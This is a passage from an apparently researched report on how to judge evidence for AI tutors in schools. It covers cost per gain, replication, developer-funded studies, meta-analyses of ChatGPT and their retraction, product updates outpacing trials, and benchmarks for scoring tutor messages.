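A small effect can still be a good purchase if it is cheap enough. Kraft combines the size of an effect with its cost, and the Shanker Institute's *Interpreting Effect Sizes In Education Research* considers the actual thresholds a real gain in practical usefulness. To compare programmes directly, a district can work out the cost of raising one pupil's score by 0.1 SD:

cost per 0.1 SD = 0.1 × cost per pupil ÷ effect size

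Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15 per pupil per year. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (2023) puts human tutoring at $2,500 or more per student, and Oreopoulos and Low put intensive programmes at several thousand dollars.

| Programme | Cost per pupil | Effect | Cost per 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo, both years | $15 | 0.062 SD | $24 |
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo, second year | $15 | 0.084 SD | $18 |
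| Human tutoring, lower average | $2,500 | 0.29 SD | $862 |
| Human tutoring, higher average | $2,500 | 0.37 SD | $676 |

On these figures, the software is roughly 30 to 50 times cheaper for the same total gain. The true ratio could be very different, because the margin of error for the second-year effect runs from almost zero to about 0.16 SD. A gain of 0.1 SD costs about $9 at the top of that range and hundreds of dollars near the bottom.

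The $15 also covers only the licence. The district was already paying adults to run daily remedial sessions, and the research team helped put the programme in place. A district that had to create the sessions, with one adult at $40 an hour supervising six pupils for 75 hours a year, would spend another $500 per pupil. At the Tennessee effect sizes, a gain of 0.1 SD would then cost between $613 and $831, about as much as with human tutors. The sessions might produce a bigger gain in such a district, since the pupils would otherwise have had no remedial teaching, but the Tennessee trial did not test that.

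The calculation also does not show that the AI is good value, because the trial could not separate the tutor's effect from the effect of the practice. The cost per gain of adding Khanmigo to Khan Academy is still unknown.

A low cost per 0.1 SD doesn't mean a district can buy unlimited improvement. If a pupil needs to gain 0.3 SD, buying them five licences won't produce that gain. Oreopoulos and Low do not recommend replacing human tutors with the software, because the tutors achieve more for each pupil.

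A district may be able to pay for both human and AI tutoring. Suppose it already runs remedial sessions for 1,000 pupils and has another $250,000 to spend. If it spends everything on human tutoring at $2,500 a place, 100 pupils get a tutor and the other 900 get nothing new. If it first spends $15,000 on AI tutor licences for all 1,000, it can still afford human tutors for 94 of them.

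## Do results repeat: replication, scale and pooled studies

A district that plans its spending around the Tennessee figures assumes that its own pupils would gain as much. Researchers can test that assumption through replication, which means studying an earlier finding again with new learners, but in education they seldom do. Matthew Makel and Jonathan Plucker searched the full history of 100 leading education journals and found that only 0.13% of the articles, about one in 770, were replications, according to *Study Details Shortage of Replication in Education Research* (2014), a summary from the American Educational Research Association (AERA).

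About two-thirds of these replications confirmed the original finding, but the success rate varied greatly with who ran them. It was 88.7% when the original authors repeated their own study in the same publication, and 54% when an entirely new team did the replication. The original authors may be better at running the programme, or they may be less willing to publish their own failures. Schools usually have to run a tutor without its inventors, so the 54% figure is the better guide for them.

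### What usually happens to promising programmes

In *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019) collected 141 large randomised trials with more than 1.2 million pupils. England's Education Endowment Foundation and a US government centre had commissioned the trials to test programmes that already looked promising. Both funders publish every result, so disappointing results did not go unpublished.

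The average effect was 0.06 SD. Inglis translates this as a 51.7% chance that a randomly chosen programme pupil would outscore a randomly chosen comparison pupil. The trials were also imprecise, with confidence intervals averaging 0.30 SD in width, so a typical result of 0.06 SD was compatible with anything from a loss of 0.09 SD to a gain of 0.21 SD.

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also tested whether each trial's data were at least three times as likely if the intervention worked as if it had no effect, or the reverse. The data favoured a benefit in 23% of trials, favoured no effect in 38%, and were inconclusive in 40%. In its reply, *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, the Education Endowment Foundation points out that the analysis covers only each trial's headline result. But Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, found no appreciable improvement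 in the precision of the Foundation's trials up to 2025.

A buyer can use this record to temper an exciting first result. Suppose the true effects of promising programmes average 0.06 SD and typically differ from that by 0.10 SD. A first trial of a new tutor finds a gain of 0.26 SD, with a standard error (roughly half the margin of error) of 0.12. These are close to the figures from Sierra Leone. The best guess lies between the trial's result and the usual one:

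weight on the trial = 0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.12²) = 0.41

best guess = 0.41 × 0.26 + 0.59 × 0.06 = 0.14 SD

If a second trial of the same size also found 0.26 SD, the best guess would rise to 0.18 SD. This estimate depends on whether the past trials are a suitable comparison. The 141 trials took place in England and the United States, and a tutor might add more in a country where ordinary lessons are much weaker. Still, a buyer who expects the full 0.26 SD will usually be disappointed. Straight Talk on Evidence warns that more rigorous studies overturn most positive findings from preliminary ones.

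### Two older tutors that got a second look

Cognitive Tutor Algebra I was an American course that combined ordinary lessons with an intelligent tutoring system, a type of tutoring software that predates language models. In a study published in 2014, John Pane and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, tested the course in nearly 150 middle and high schools in seven states. They chose by lottery which schools would use it for two years.

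In the first year, pupils in schools using the course did no better in algebra than pupils in other schools. In the second year, a new set of pupils took the course, and those in high schools scored about 0.20 SD higher. The middle-school estimate was similar but not statistically significant.

The second-year pupils were new, so the gain did not come from two years of practice. Teachers may have needed the first year to learn how to run the course, but the trial could not establish this. If the trial had ended after one year, the researchers would have reported that the course had no effect. The Tennessee trial also showed almost no effect in its first year, then an effect of 0.084 SD in its second.

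A tutor may still turn out to help learners after a poor first year. But a company can use that argument to excuse any failure, and if it keeps extending a trial until it gets a good year, one will eventually occur by chance. The RAND result deserves more trust because the researchers had planned both years from the start.

ASSISTments, a free website for mathematics homework, gives pupils immediate feedback on whether their answers are right and shows teachers which problems pupils struggled with. Jeremy Roschelle and colleagues tested it in 43 schools in Maine, and in 2016 they reported that seventh-graders in the schools using it scored 0.18 SD higher on a standardised test. Maine gave all its seventh-graders laptops, so it was unclear whether the effect would be as large elsewhere.

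Researchers at WestEd, another research organisation, repeated the trial in 63 schools in North Carolina between 2018 and 2020. The pandemic closed the schools and the state cancelled its tests, so the researchers used the pupils' eighth-grade scores from the following year. Pupils who had been in ASSISTments schools scored about 0.10 SD higher.

The replication gives encouraging but imperfect support for the Maine result. The smaller gain could reflect chance, the interrupted year or the delay before the test, and a gain that lasts a year is worth more than one that soon fades. But the researchers had not planned this comparison. Mingyu Feng, who led the replication, had also worked on the Maine trial, so the team was not entirely new. A district choosing ASSISTments would be wiser to expect a gain of 0.10 SD than 0.18.

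### When the seller pays for the study

Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, compared developers' and independent evaluations in the What Works Clearinghouse's collection of studies. They counted a study as the developer's if the developer had carried it out or paid for it. For the same programme, developers' studies found effects 1.7 times as large on average. At that ratio, if a company reports an effect of 0.17 SD, an independent team would find about 0.10 SD.

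*Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), from the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, summarises the evidence against the explanation that companies simply pay for studies of better products. The strongest part of that evidence is the comparison between developers' and independent studies of the same programme. An early draft of the work, which The Hechinger Report described in 2019, covered 96 independent studies and 73 developers' studies, and 18 programmes had both kinds.

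Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results. A government or charity that funds a trial expects a report whatever the result, but a company can call a failed trial a "pilot" and leave it unpublished. Developers can also write their own tests or drop pupils who would weaken the results from the analysis. The reading specialist Timothy Shanahan recalled a study that removed struggling readers who had not finished the programme but kept low-scoring struggling readers in the comparison group.

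All of these studies had passed the Clearinghouse's screening, so it is still necessary to ask who paid for a study that has a good rating. Recent trials of AI tutors vary in how independent the evaluators were. Google ran the Sierra Leone trial of its own product, though it hired outsiders to write and run the tests. The Tennessee researchers were independent of Khan Academy. At Maryland, the university tested an assistant it had built and still published an unfavourable result.

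### Smaller gains in bigger programmes

Even a sound independent trial may overstate what a school system will get, because trials are usually much smaller than the programmes that follow. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, pooled 265 randomised trials of human tutoring. The average effect was 0.42 SD, but it fell steeply as programmes grew:

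| Pupils offered tutoring | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 SD |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 SD |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 SD |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 SD |

When Kraft and colleagues kept only American trials with standardised tests, the average effect was 0.21 SD for programmes with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. The 0.16 figure is uncertain because only nine trials in the whole collection were that large.

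Non-randomised studies of recent government programmes mostly found even smaller effects. Tutoring and small-group teaching for more than 12,000 pupils in eight American districts had estimated effects of 0.03 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in reading, neither statistically significant. England's National Tutoring Programme raised primary pupils' scores by 0.06 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in English but had no effect on pupils aged about 14 to 16.

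Kraft and colleagues offer several explanations. Researchers may not publish studies of small programmes that failed, though the evidence for this was mixed. Small programmes often serve pupils with similar scores, which makes the effect size larger. Larger programmes tend to have more pupils per tutor and fewer hours of tutoring, and they may reach pupils who stand to gain less. Recent studies also suggest that programmes often run less well as they expand.

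AI tutoring avoids one of these problems, because a district that adds 10,000 pupils does not have to find more tutors, and every pupil gets the same software. But finding more adults to support its use, such as the trained teachers and tablet monitors in Sierra Leone, is as hard as ever.

The decline also changes the comparison with human tutors, because the usual benchmark of 0.29 to 0.37 SD comes from reviews that include many small programmes. A large district might get only 0.16 SD from human tutoring, which is about twice the second-year effect in Tennessee, rather than the four times implied by the benchmark. At $2,500 per pupil, human tutoring would then cost about $1,560 for each 0.1 SD.

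### How a meta-analysis makes an average

A meta-analysis gives precise studies more weight in its average, using a formula like this:

weight = 1 ÷ (variance from chance + variance between studies)

The variance from chance is roughly 4 divided by the number of pupils, if the two groups are equal in size. The variance between studies measures how far the true effects differ from one study to another. Suppose three studies of AI tutors have these results:

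| Pupils | Effect | Weight if the true effect is the same everywhere | Weight if true effects differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 SD | 1% | 11% |
| 400 | 0.20 SD | 9% | 38% |
| 4,000 | 0.05 SD | 90% | 51% |

The average is 0.07 SD with the first set of weights and 0.19 SD with the second, which uses a standard estimate of the variance between studies (0.027 in this example). The more the studies disagree, the closer the weight of a trial of 40 pupils gets to that of a trial of 4,000. This is reasonable if the small study is sound and the tutor really worked better there, but an exaggerated result would distort the average.

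In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT. They reported an average gain in learning performance of 0.87 standard deviations (SD), enough to move an average student to about the 81st percentile and more than twice the benefit of human tutoring. Deng and colleagues had reported 0.70 SD from 62 studies the same year. Zhang, in *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?*, pooled 52 studies of generative AI and found an average of 1.19 SD. Yeo and Lansford (2025), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning*, reviewed 228 studies of various kinds of AI and reported a correlation of 0.53 with cognitive outcomes, equivalent to roughly 1.25 SD.

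### What was inside the averages

The editor of Humanities and Social Sciences Communications retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026. The journal's *Retraction Note* cites discrepancies in its meta-analysis, which Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic first pointed out, and says Wang and Fan did not respond to correspondence about the retraction. By then the paper had 270 citations and about 492,000 accesses, according to GovTech.

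In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 51 papers that Wang and Fan had pooled. They found that one paper duplicated another, one had been retracted by its publisher, one lacked a proper comparison group, and one was itself a meta-analysis. In two more, students never used ChatGPT themselves.

That left 46 comparisons. Ten relied on indirect measures of learning, such as students' opinions of how much they had learned. In another eight, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. Deng and colleagues' collection had seven such comparisons. In one study, students translated a text with ChatGPT while the comparison group translated it by hand, and the meta-analysis counted the difference as a gain in performance.

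Only 28 of the 46 comparisons measured learning with an unaided test or task, and the ChatGPT group did better in 18 of those. Lawson and colleagues then checked whether both groups had similar teaching methods, equal practice for the test and equal time. Of the 18 favourable comparisons, two clearly met all three conditions and six clearly did not. For the other ten, the papers did not describe the lessons well enough to tell. In a typical unfair comparison, one group had ChatGPT's help with a problem and the other had no help, so a textbook might have produced the same gain.

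Of all 46 comparisons, only three clearly met every condition, but 29 did when Lawson and colleagues gave the papers the benefit of the doubt on missing information. Many of the studies may therefore have been fairer than their descriptions show. Judging them also takes interpretation. In an early round of checking, the reviewers agreed on only 60% of their judgments, and they rewrote the categories before continuing.

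The two meta-analyses also largely averaged the same studies, since 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 papers were in Deng and colleagues' collection. The second is therefore not an independent confirmation of the first.

Most of the studies were also small. According to GovTech, Ilkka Tuomi, the critic of evidence rankings, noted that fewer than 35 students used ChatGPT in 33 of the 51 studies. In groups that small, only gains of about half a standard deviation or more would be statistically significant, so selective publication would exaggerate the effect.

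Statisticians can look for this distortion, called publication bias, by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones and whether results just short of significance are suspiciously rare. They then adjust the average to estimate what it would have been if every study had been published. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* applies such an adjustment to Wang and Fan's data, and the evidence of a benefit disappears. But these adjustments can overcorrect. Small programmes sometimes do work better because someone runs them carefully, and the larger effects in small studies would then be partly real.

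### A review of the reviews

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, a 2026 preprint by František Bartoš and colleagues, covers 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. After adjustment for publication bias, the average effect was 0.196 SD, about a third of the unadjusted figure. The plausible range for that average is zero to 0.323 SD.

The spread between studies matters more to a buyer than the average. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could range from a loss of 1.5 SD to a gain of 1.9 SD. Both extremes are far beyond what any credible trial of an AI tutor has found, which suggests that the 67 meta-analyses mixed very different products, comparisons and tests. None of the subgroups they examined showed a consistent benefit, so a school can't use the average to choose a tutor.

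Ben Williamson discusses this work in *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a Code Acts in Education blog post that the National Education Policy Center republished. He also describes an audit by Patrick O'Neill, who concluded that none of the meta-analyses he examined provided a valid basis for its claims. Bartoš and colleagues, by contrast, still think it plausible that AI helps people learn, but find the existing studies too poor to support recommendations.

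Some pooled results are smaller. *Does Artificial Intelligence-Powered Educational Agents Affect Students' Learning?* reports an average effect of 0.26 SD from 37 studies. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) keep a "living" meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, which they update as studies appear. Their first version had 15 studies and an average of 0.31 SD. By the fifth version, with 34 studies, the average was 0.57 SD and they found no evidence of publication bias. The average may have risen because the AI models improved. But tests for publication bias often miss it with only 34 studies, and the average nearly doubled within a few updates, so it is not yet stable enough to plan around.

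A meta-analysis is easier to use when all its studies ask the same question. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 41 studies that compared AI and human feedback. Students with AI feedback did 0.25 SD better, but the margin of error ran from 0.11 SD worse to 0.60 SD better. A university can conclude that AI feedback is unlikely to be much worse than human feedback, but not that the two are equally good.

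Studies may use different tests. In *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should report raw effects, such as marks gained, because dividing them by the standard deviation makes results from different tests look more comparable than they are.

### What replicating an AI tutor's result would take

The UK trial in which tutors vetted LearnLM's messages has a larger successor. Eedi's *Launched* describes a 12-week trial with 1,525 students in ten UK secondary schools. It uses STAR Maths, an assessment from another company, Renaissance, instead of questions from Eedi's own platform. There are four groups:

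- One group gets practice questions and recorded videos.
- Another gets an AI tutor that knows the question and the student's likely misconception.
- A further group gets the same AI tutor with extra information about the student.
- The last group gets a human tutor without AI.

Comparing the two AI groups will show what the extra information adds, and comparing them with the human tutors will show what the AI's drafts add. But a human tutor again checks every AI message, so these comparisons won't test the AI teaching on its own. *Five Years of Tutoring Research*, from the National Student Support Accelerator, notes that rigorous evidence on fully autonomous tutors is still limited.

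The trial may also be too small to answer its most interesting question, which is whether extra information about the student makes a difference. Each group has about 380 students. If the lottery assigned students individually, a comparison of two groups could reliably detect a difference of about 0.20 SD, or 0.14 SD if earlier scores explain half the variation in final ones. The actual difference could easily be smaller. Eedi calls the findings of its first trial "signposts, not conclusions" and promised results from this one for summer 2026.

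Eedi is again working with Google DeepMind, so this is a developer extending its own research. An independent replication would need a new team to test the same tutor with new pupils, against the same alternative and with a similar test taken without help. It should also be larger than the original, because if the first trial only just reached statistical significance, a second trial of the same size has about an even chance of falling short of significance, even when the first estimate was exactly right. Readers should therefore compare the two estimates and their margins of error before calling the replication a failure.

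Whoever runs the new trial should preregister it, which means publishing the plan before seeing any results. The plan states the main test, which pupils will be included, how long the trial will last and how the data will be analysed. Without a published plan, a team can measure a dozen outcomes and present the best result as the one it meant to test. A public registry also lets anyone find trials that started but never reported results. The Society for Research on Educational Effectiveness opened one in 2018.

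Preregistration does not fix a bad comparison, and a company can preregister a trial designed to make its product look good. Schools change their timetables, so researchers sometimes have to depart from the registered plan. That is acceptable if they make the change before seeing the scores and record what changed, when and why.

An evaluation can carry a university's name without being independent. The two funders behind the 141 large trials require outside evaluators to carry out the randomisation and analyse the data, and the funders publish the findings whatever they are. For an AI tutor, the evaluator would also need the usage records of every pupil who was offered it, not only those of active users. The contract should let the evaluator publish without the company's approval.

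A company can pay for an evaluation on these terms, and many useful trials would not happen otherwise. But buyers should know about the payment. The published studies did not always disclose it, so Wolf often had to ask the researchers who had funded their work.

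## When the product changes faster than the study

A replication tests the same tutor again, but the company may have stopped selling that version by the time a new team has recruited schools. A company can replace a tutor's language model, instructions or screen layout within months. The Tennessee trial took two school years, and its results came out in August 2026. The Turkish experiment used GPT-4 in autumn 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2025.

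*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two parts of this problem. Evaluation lag is the wait between a product's arrival and the first credible evidence about it. Intervention drift is how much the product changes during that wait. Because of drift, even an accurate trial of one version can be a poor guide to the version on sale.

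### A finding that survived an update

For the first year and a half of the Tennessee trial, pupils had to click an icon or a suggested prompt to open Khanmigo. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made it open by itself shortly after the page loaded. Pupils had been ignoring the tutor before the change, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change afterwards in how often pupils sent it messages, including after mistakes, or in how many they sent once they had started.

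Every pupil got the new version at the same time, so this comparison is between use before and after the switch. If pupils were also losing interest as the year went on, that could have hidden a small rise in use. The programme's largest effect on test scores came in the term after the switch, but the new default is an unlikely cause because pupils didn't message Khanmigo more.

Khan Academy later redesigned the product so that Khanmigo becomes active throughout practice, but districts got that version after the trial had ended, so the trial cannot show whether the redesign works. It does give buyers good reason to ask for usage figures, because an earlier attempt to make the tutor more prominent to pupils made no noticeable difference.

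### What an old result is still worth

Evidence about a retired version fades gradually. Take the tutor whose first trial found a gain of 0.26 SD, which the record of past trials reduced to a best guess of 0.14. That guess has a standard error of about 0.077. Suppose each later update moves the true effect up or down by about 0.05 SD, and neither direction is more likely:

standard error now = √(0.077² + number of updates × 0.05²)

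| Updates since the trial | Best guess | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 SD | −0.01 to 0.29 SD |
| One | 0.14 SD | −0.04 to 0.32 SD |
| Four | 0.14 SD | −0.11 to 0.39 SD |

After each update, the study's result is still the best guess of the product's effect on learning, but the buyer should be less sure of it. How fast that confidence should fall depends on how much a typical update affects learning, which nobody has measured.

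Updates don't always improve a model, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed, so companies can't safely treat an old result as a minimum. A more capable model can also do more harm if pupils copy from it. Students in Turkey copied GPT Base even though it was often wrong, and they would have had more reason to copy a model that was nearly always right.

### Changes that can break a finding

Harrison and colleagues expect the technology to change fastest, teaching features such as adaptive practice to change more slowly, and the aim behind those features to change least. A small technical change can still undo a teaching feature.

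The tutor's instructions are the clearest example. In the Turkish study, giving the model the correct solutions and instructing it to give hints was enough to prevent the harm that the same model otherwise did. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,637 replies from GPT-4o-mini to students on a university AI course, where the model's only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." More than 95% of the replies explained an approach or gave a complete solution, and only 0.3% were hints. If an update made a tutor follow its instructions to give hints less reliably, it could start giving students answers instead, while its name and appearance stayed the same.

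A new model can change how the tutor responds to pressure. In the truss test, GPT-6 Astra stood by correct student work much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This was an improvement, but a school relying on the older model's result would have badly misjudged the newer one.

A finding can also stop applying when a school changes how it uses the tutor, even if the software stays the same. A result from supervised lessons may not hold for homework, where pupils have their phones and nobody is watching.

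### Comparing versions inside the product

The fastest method is an A/B test, in which the company randomly gives some users one version and the rest another. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, describe how Khan Academy uses A/B tests, together with tests that involve no pupils, to judge changes to Khanmigo. New models, instructions and forms of personalisation have all affected Khanmigo's results on measures of tutoring quality and engagement.

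A company can test a change to its tutor quickly if it has many users and the software records the outcome automatically. Suppose 60% of pupils get the next question right after talking to the current tutor, and the company wants to detect a rise to 62%. It needs about 9,300 pupils in each group, so a product with 20,000 pupils a day could finish the test in one day.

A company's A/B test shows only which version of its product is better. In Turkey, a live comparison of the two GPT-4 products would have shown that students did better with GPT Tutor, both in practice and in the exam. It would not have shown that students with textbooks did just as well in the exam, because companies rarely include a textbook group in their A/B tests.

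Success on the next question is also an unreliable measure of learning, because much of a tutor's advantage can disappear once the help stops. In the Turkish study, a team that looked only at practice scores would have kept GPT Base. A company could check its next-question results by giving some pupils in its live comparisons an unaided test a month later. If the same version keeps doing better on both, the company can put some trust in the faster measure.

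### Small trials run by teachers

Harrison and colleagues propose micro-randomised trials that teachers run in their own classes. A shared online platform handles the randomisation and analyses the scores. Each trial is small and quick enough to repeat when the product changes.

They tried this with Medly, an AI tutor that gives pupils in England practice and feedback on written answers for GCSEs, the exams they take at about 16. Pupils in Years 9 and 10 revised one topic they had already been taught in biology, chemistry or physics. For four weeks, the platform randomly assigned each pupil to either one Medly activity of about 30 minutes a week or 30 minutes a week of revision with anything else they liked. The comparison fairly tested Medly's added value, since some of the other pupils had revision websites such as BBC Bitesize.

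Of 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the last one. Those assigned to Medly averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the others 11.39, after adjustment for earlier scores. The gain of 2.56 marks is 0.33 SD, with a margin of error from 0.18 to 0.48. The gain was 2.93 marks in both biology and physics, but biology scores were less spread out, so the same gain is 0.52 SD in biology, the largest effect of any subject, and 0.31 SD in physics. The trial found no clear difference between disadvantaged pupils and others.

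The trial's most obvious weakness is that it lost 27.7% of the Medly group and 33.2% of the comparison group. If the true effect were zero, the missing comparison pupils would have had to outscore the missing Medly pupils by about six marks, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. That would be odd, so the missing scores probably don't explain the whole gain, though they could have inflated it.

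The test is a bigger worry. Medly teaches pupils to write answers that meet exam-board criteria, and the trial's test had five questions based on the same curriculum. An AI marked the answers and the class teacher checked them, so there were no independent markers who didn't know which pupils had used Medly. If the marking software gives higher marks to the style of answer that an AI tutor teaches, part of the measured gain comes from style.

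The two groups may not have revised for the same length of time either. Medly's logs recorded what its users did, but the trial had no equivalent record for pupils revising by themselves. Surveys about what happened came back from only six of the 39 teachers' trials, and in four of those the pupils used Medly during lessons.

Medly paid for the evaluation, which covered schools already using its platform. Pupils scored about 0.18 marks higher for each extra question they answered, but Harrison and colleagues do not claim that the extra practice caused the difference. They call the main finding a provisional signal that needs replication.

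Their plan is to repeat such trials as the product changes and look at how the effects vary. This takes more than one repeat. The Medly estimate has a margin of error of ±0.15 SD, so the difference between two trials of that size has a margin of about ±0.21 SD. If an update halved the benefit, a single repeat would usually fail to detect the change. Ten trials could reveal a trend, provided the company has to publish all of them.

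Anyone collecting these trials would also need to know which version each one tested. Harrison and colleagues ask evaluators to record this, but their own paper does not name the language models inside Medly or give the trial's dates.

### Building evidence in stages

Some researchers want a scale of evidence that starts before a product is ready for a trial. Andres and Whitmer (2025) present one in *The LEVI training Hub* for the Learning Engineering Virtual Institute, a group of projects that aims to double the rate at which American middle-school pupils learn mathematics. They argue that the evidence tiers in American law miss important early stages of AI products.

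Their framework is a grid with five levels of research method on one side, from randomised trials down to qualitative studies and modelling, and outcomes on the other, such as mathematics gains, engagement or the performance of the AI model. A randomised trial showing that pupils spend longer on a company's tutor would rank high for method, but its result would fall under engagement. This prevents the common but misleading practice of putting "proven in a randomised trial" beside a claim about achievement when the trial never measured achievement.

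Alicea and McCormick (2026), in *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, recommend "implementation research and development", which means testing and refining a tool in real classrooms before a large trial. They would first ask whether the tool changes the behaviour it targets. With an AI coach for teachers, for example, researchers would check whether teaching changes before looking for better results among pupils. In one study, the organisation Teaching Lab is comparing its standard AI coach with a version that puts more emphasis on student-centred teaching.

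This order would have saved time in Tennessee. A month of message records would have shown that pupils weren't talking to Khanmigo, so there was little point in waiting two years to measure how those conversations affected their scores. The whole programme was still worth testing, because the practice itself could help.

Random assignment gives a fair comparison even if the product changes every week, but the result is then the average effect of all the versions that pupils used. Alicea and McCormick therefore overstate one point when they say that randomised trials assume a stable intervention.

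### Scoring the tutor's messages

A benchmark can test a new version in an afternoon without any pupils. Typically, the model receives a conversation in which a student has made a mistake, and it generates the tutor's next message. People or another language model then score the message.

Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, trained a small model to score tutor messages on whether they recognise the mistake, locate it, offer useful guidance and make clear what the student should do next. In July 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 82.9%, ChatGPT 5.5 Instant 80.8%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 80.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 74.0%. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so these scores went out of date as quickly as any trial's results, though updating them costs much less.

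*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compares the teaching quality of replies by expert tutors, novice tutors and language models to the same student mistakes. The experts scored above average and the novices well below it. The models' scores varied widely, with the better models close to the experts.

Researchers largely don't know whether higher scores mean more learning. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) examined 88 studies of tutoring with language models in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* Of these, 77 evaluated teaching quality, but only ten measured human learning directly, and only one tested delayed memory or transfer to new problems. Many of the other studies weren't designed to measure learning, but developers still have dozens of ways to score a tutor and hardly any evidence about which scores reflect learning.

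Lee and colleagues tested one plausible score, which rates how directly each reply helps, from saying almost nothing to solving the problem. The score predicted what students did next: after a complete solution they most often asked the model to write something else, and after an explanation they most often asked about a concept. But including the score explained only one or two percentage points more of the variation in results on three unaided exams, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the replies were explanations or solutions, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of a tutor that mostly gives hints.

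Duan, Woodhead and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues*, have begun work on a benchmark tied to what students do afterwards. They place students and tasks on one scale:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A student whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a student one point above it has a 73% chance. Using 553 conversations between Eedi's human tutors and students, the researchers found that students did better on the next related question when the tutor had set tasks that were easy for them. They then asked GPT-5.4 what it would have set at the same moments. It chose harder tasks than 20 of the 21 human tutors did, and the researchers estimated that this would lower its students' success rate on the next question by about one percentage point.

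That estimate is shaky. How easy a task is for a student depends partly on the student's ability, and abler students are more likely to get the next question right whatever the tutor does. GPT-5.4 also never taught anyone in this comparison. A trial that randomly varied the difficulty of the tutor's tasks would be a much better basis for a benchmark.

Some developers replace students with simulated ones, which makes testing even cheaper. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compares simulated students with real conversations on errors, language and learning, among other things. According to Adak and colleagues, such comparisons still find gaps between simulated and real students in all kinds of behaviour, including how they learn. Tests with simulated students who never get bored would have missed the main problem with Khanmigo. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) addresses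 this by separately scoring how well the chatbot guides the student and whether the student follows that guidance.

Once a company trains its tutor to score well on a benchmark, the score becomes even less informative. If the judge gives higher scores for guiding questions, the tutor will learn to ask more of them, even when a pupil has already lost patience. A benchmark is a good way to reject a version that misses obvious mistakes, but a high score is not evidence that pupils will learn.

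### Who runs the fast tests

Ben Williamson, quoted in Downes (2026), objects that companies' own tests are displacing independent evaluation based on "wider and multi-dimensional measures of educational impact". The alternative he has in mind is an index for judging products, developed by Kucirkova, Uppstad and colleagues in *Evaluating educational technology*. Its 15 indicators cover ethics, equity and the environment as well as whether the product works. Downes understands the concern but would not call either approach authoritative.

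In Code Acts in Education, Williamson adds that weak academic research has left a gap for technology companies to fill. Google runs trials of its own tutors, and OpenAI has built measures of learning outcomes for ChatGPT's Study Mode. Williamson also sees a problem in England, where the government is developing a national standard for AI tutors. Downes quotes him describing a sequence of prototypes, pilots and national expansion that leaves the public little room to reject AI tutoring altogether.

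People who build and fund these tools reply that slow trials produce results about products that no longer exist. Alicea and McCormick argue that a state buying AI now can't wait years for a study of an old version. *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed*, a report for England's education department, also warns that AI tools are changing faster than traditional research can follow.

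Both sides are partly right, but a study's speed doesn't determine its independence. The Medly trial took four weeks and used outside evaluators, although the company paid them. Google's Sierra Leone trial was a conventional experiment, but Google ran it. An A/B test is as fair a comparison as any other randomised experiment, and a university team could run one on a company's platform with the company's permission.

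Williamson's objection is strongest on how research questions are chosen. The company that owns the platform decides which versions to compare and which outcomes to record. It has very little reason to test its tutor against a workbook rather than against another version of the tutor. Faster testing will not fix this bias unless someone outside the company can choose some of the comparisons.

### What carries over and what needs retesting

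Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, suggest relying on evidence that isn't tied to any product. Researchers already know much about which experiences help pupils, such as personalised teaching and substantive discussion, so a school can ask whether a tool gives pupils more of them.

This is a sensible way to choose what to try, but a chatbot may only imitate the experience. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) points out how far the Tennessee gain fell short of the gain from human tutoring, even though both are called tutoring.

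A claim about design is safer if researchers have tested it in several AI products with different models. The best current candidate is that pupils learn more when the tool steers them towards hints, explanations or note-taking than when it gives them answers. Four of six experiments on this found better scores when pupils worked unaided. But *Turning Errors into Successes* calls the evidence for tutors that withhold answers "modest at best", and Walker and colleagues find it still unclear which design features matter. A buyer can expect the principle to hold when the model changes, but can't expect the gain to stay the same size.

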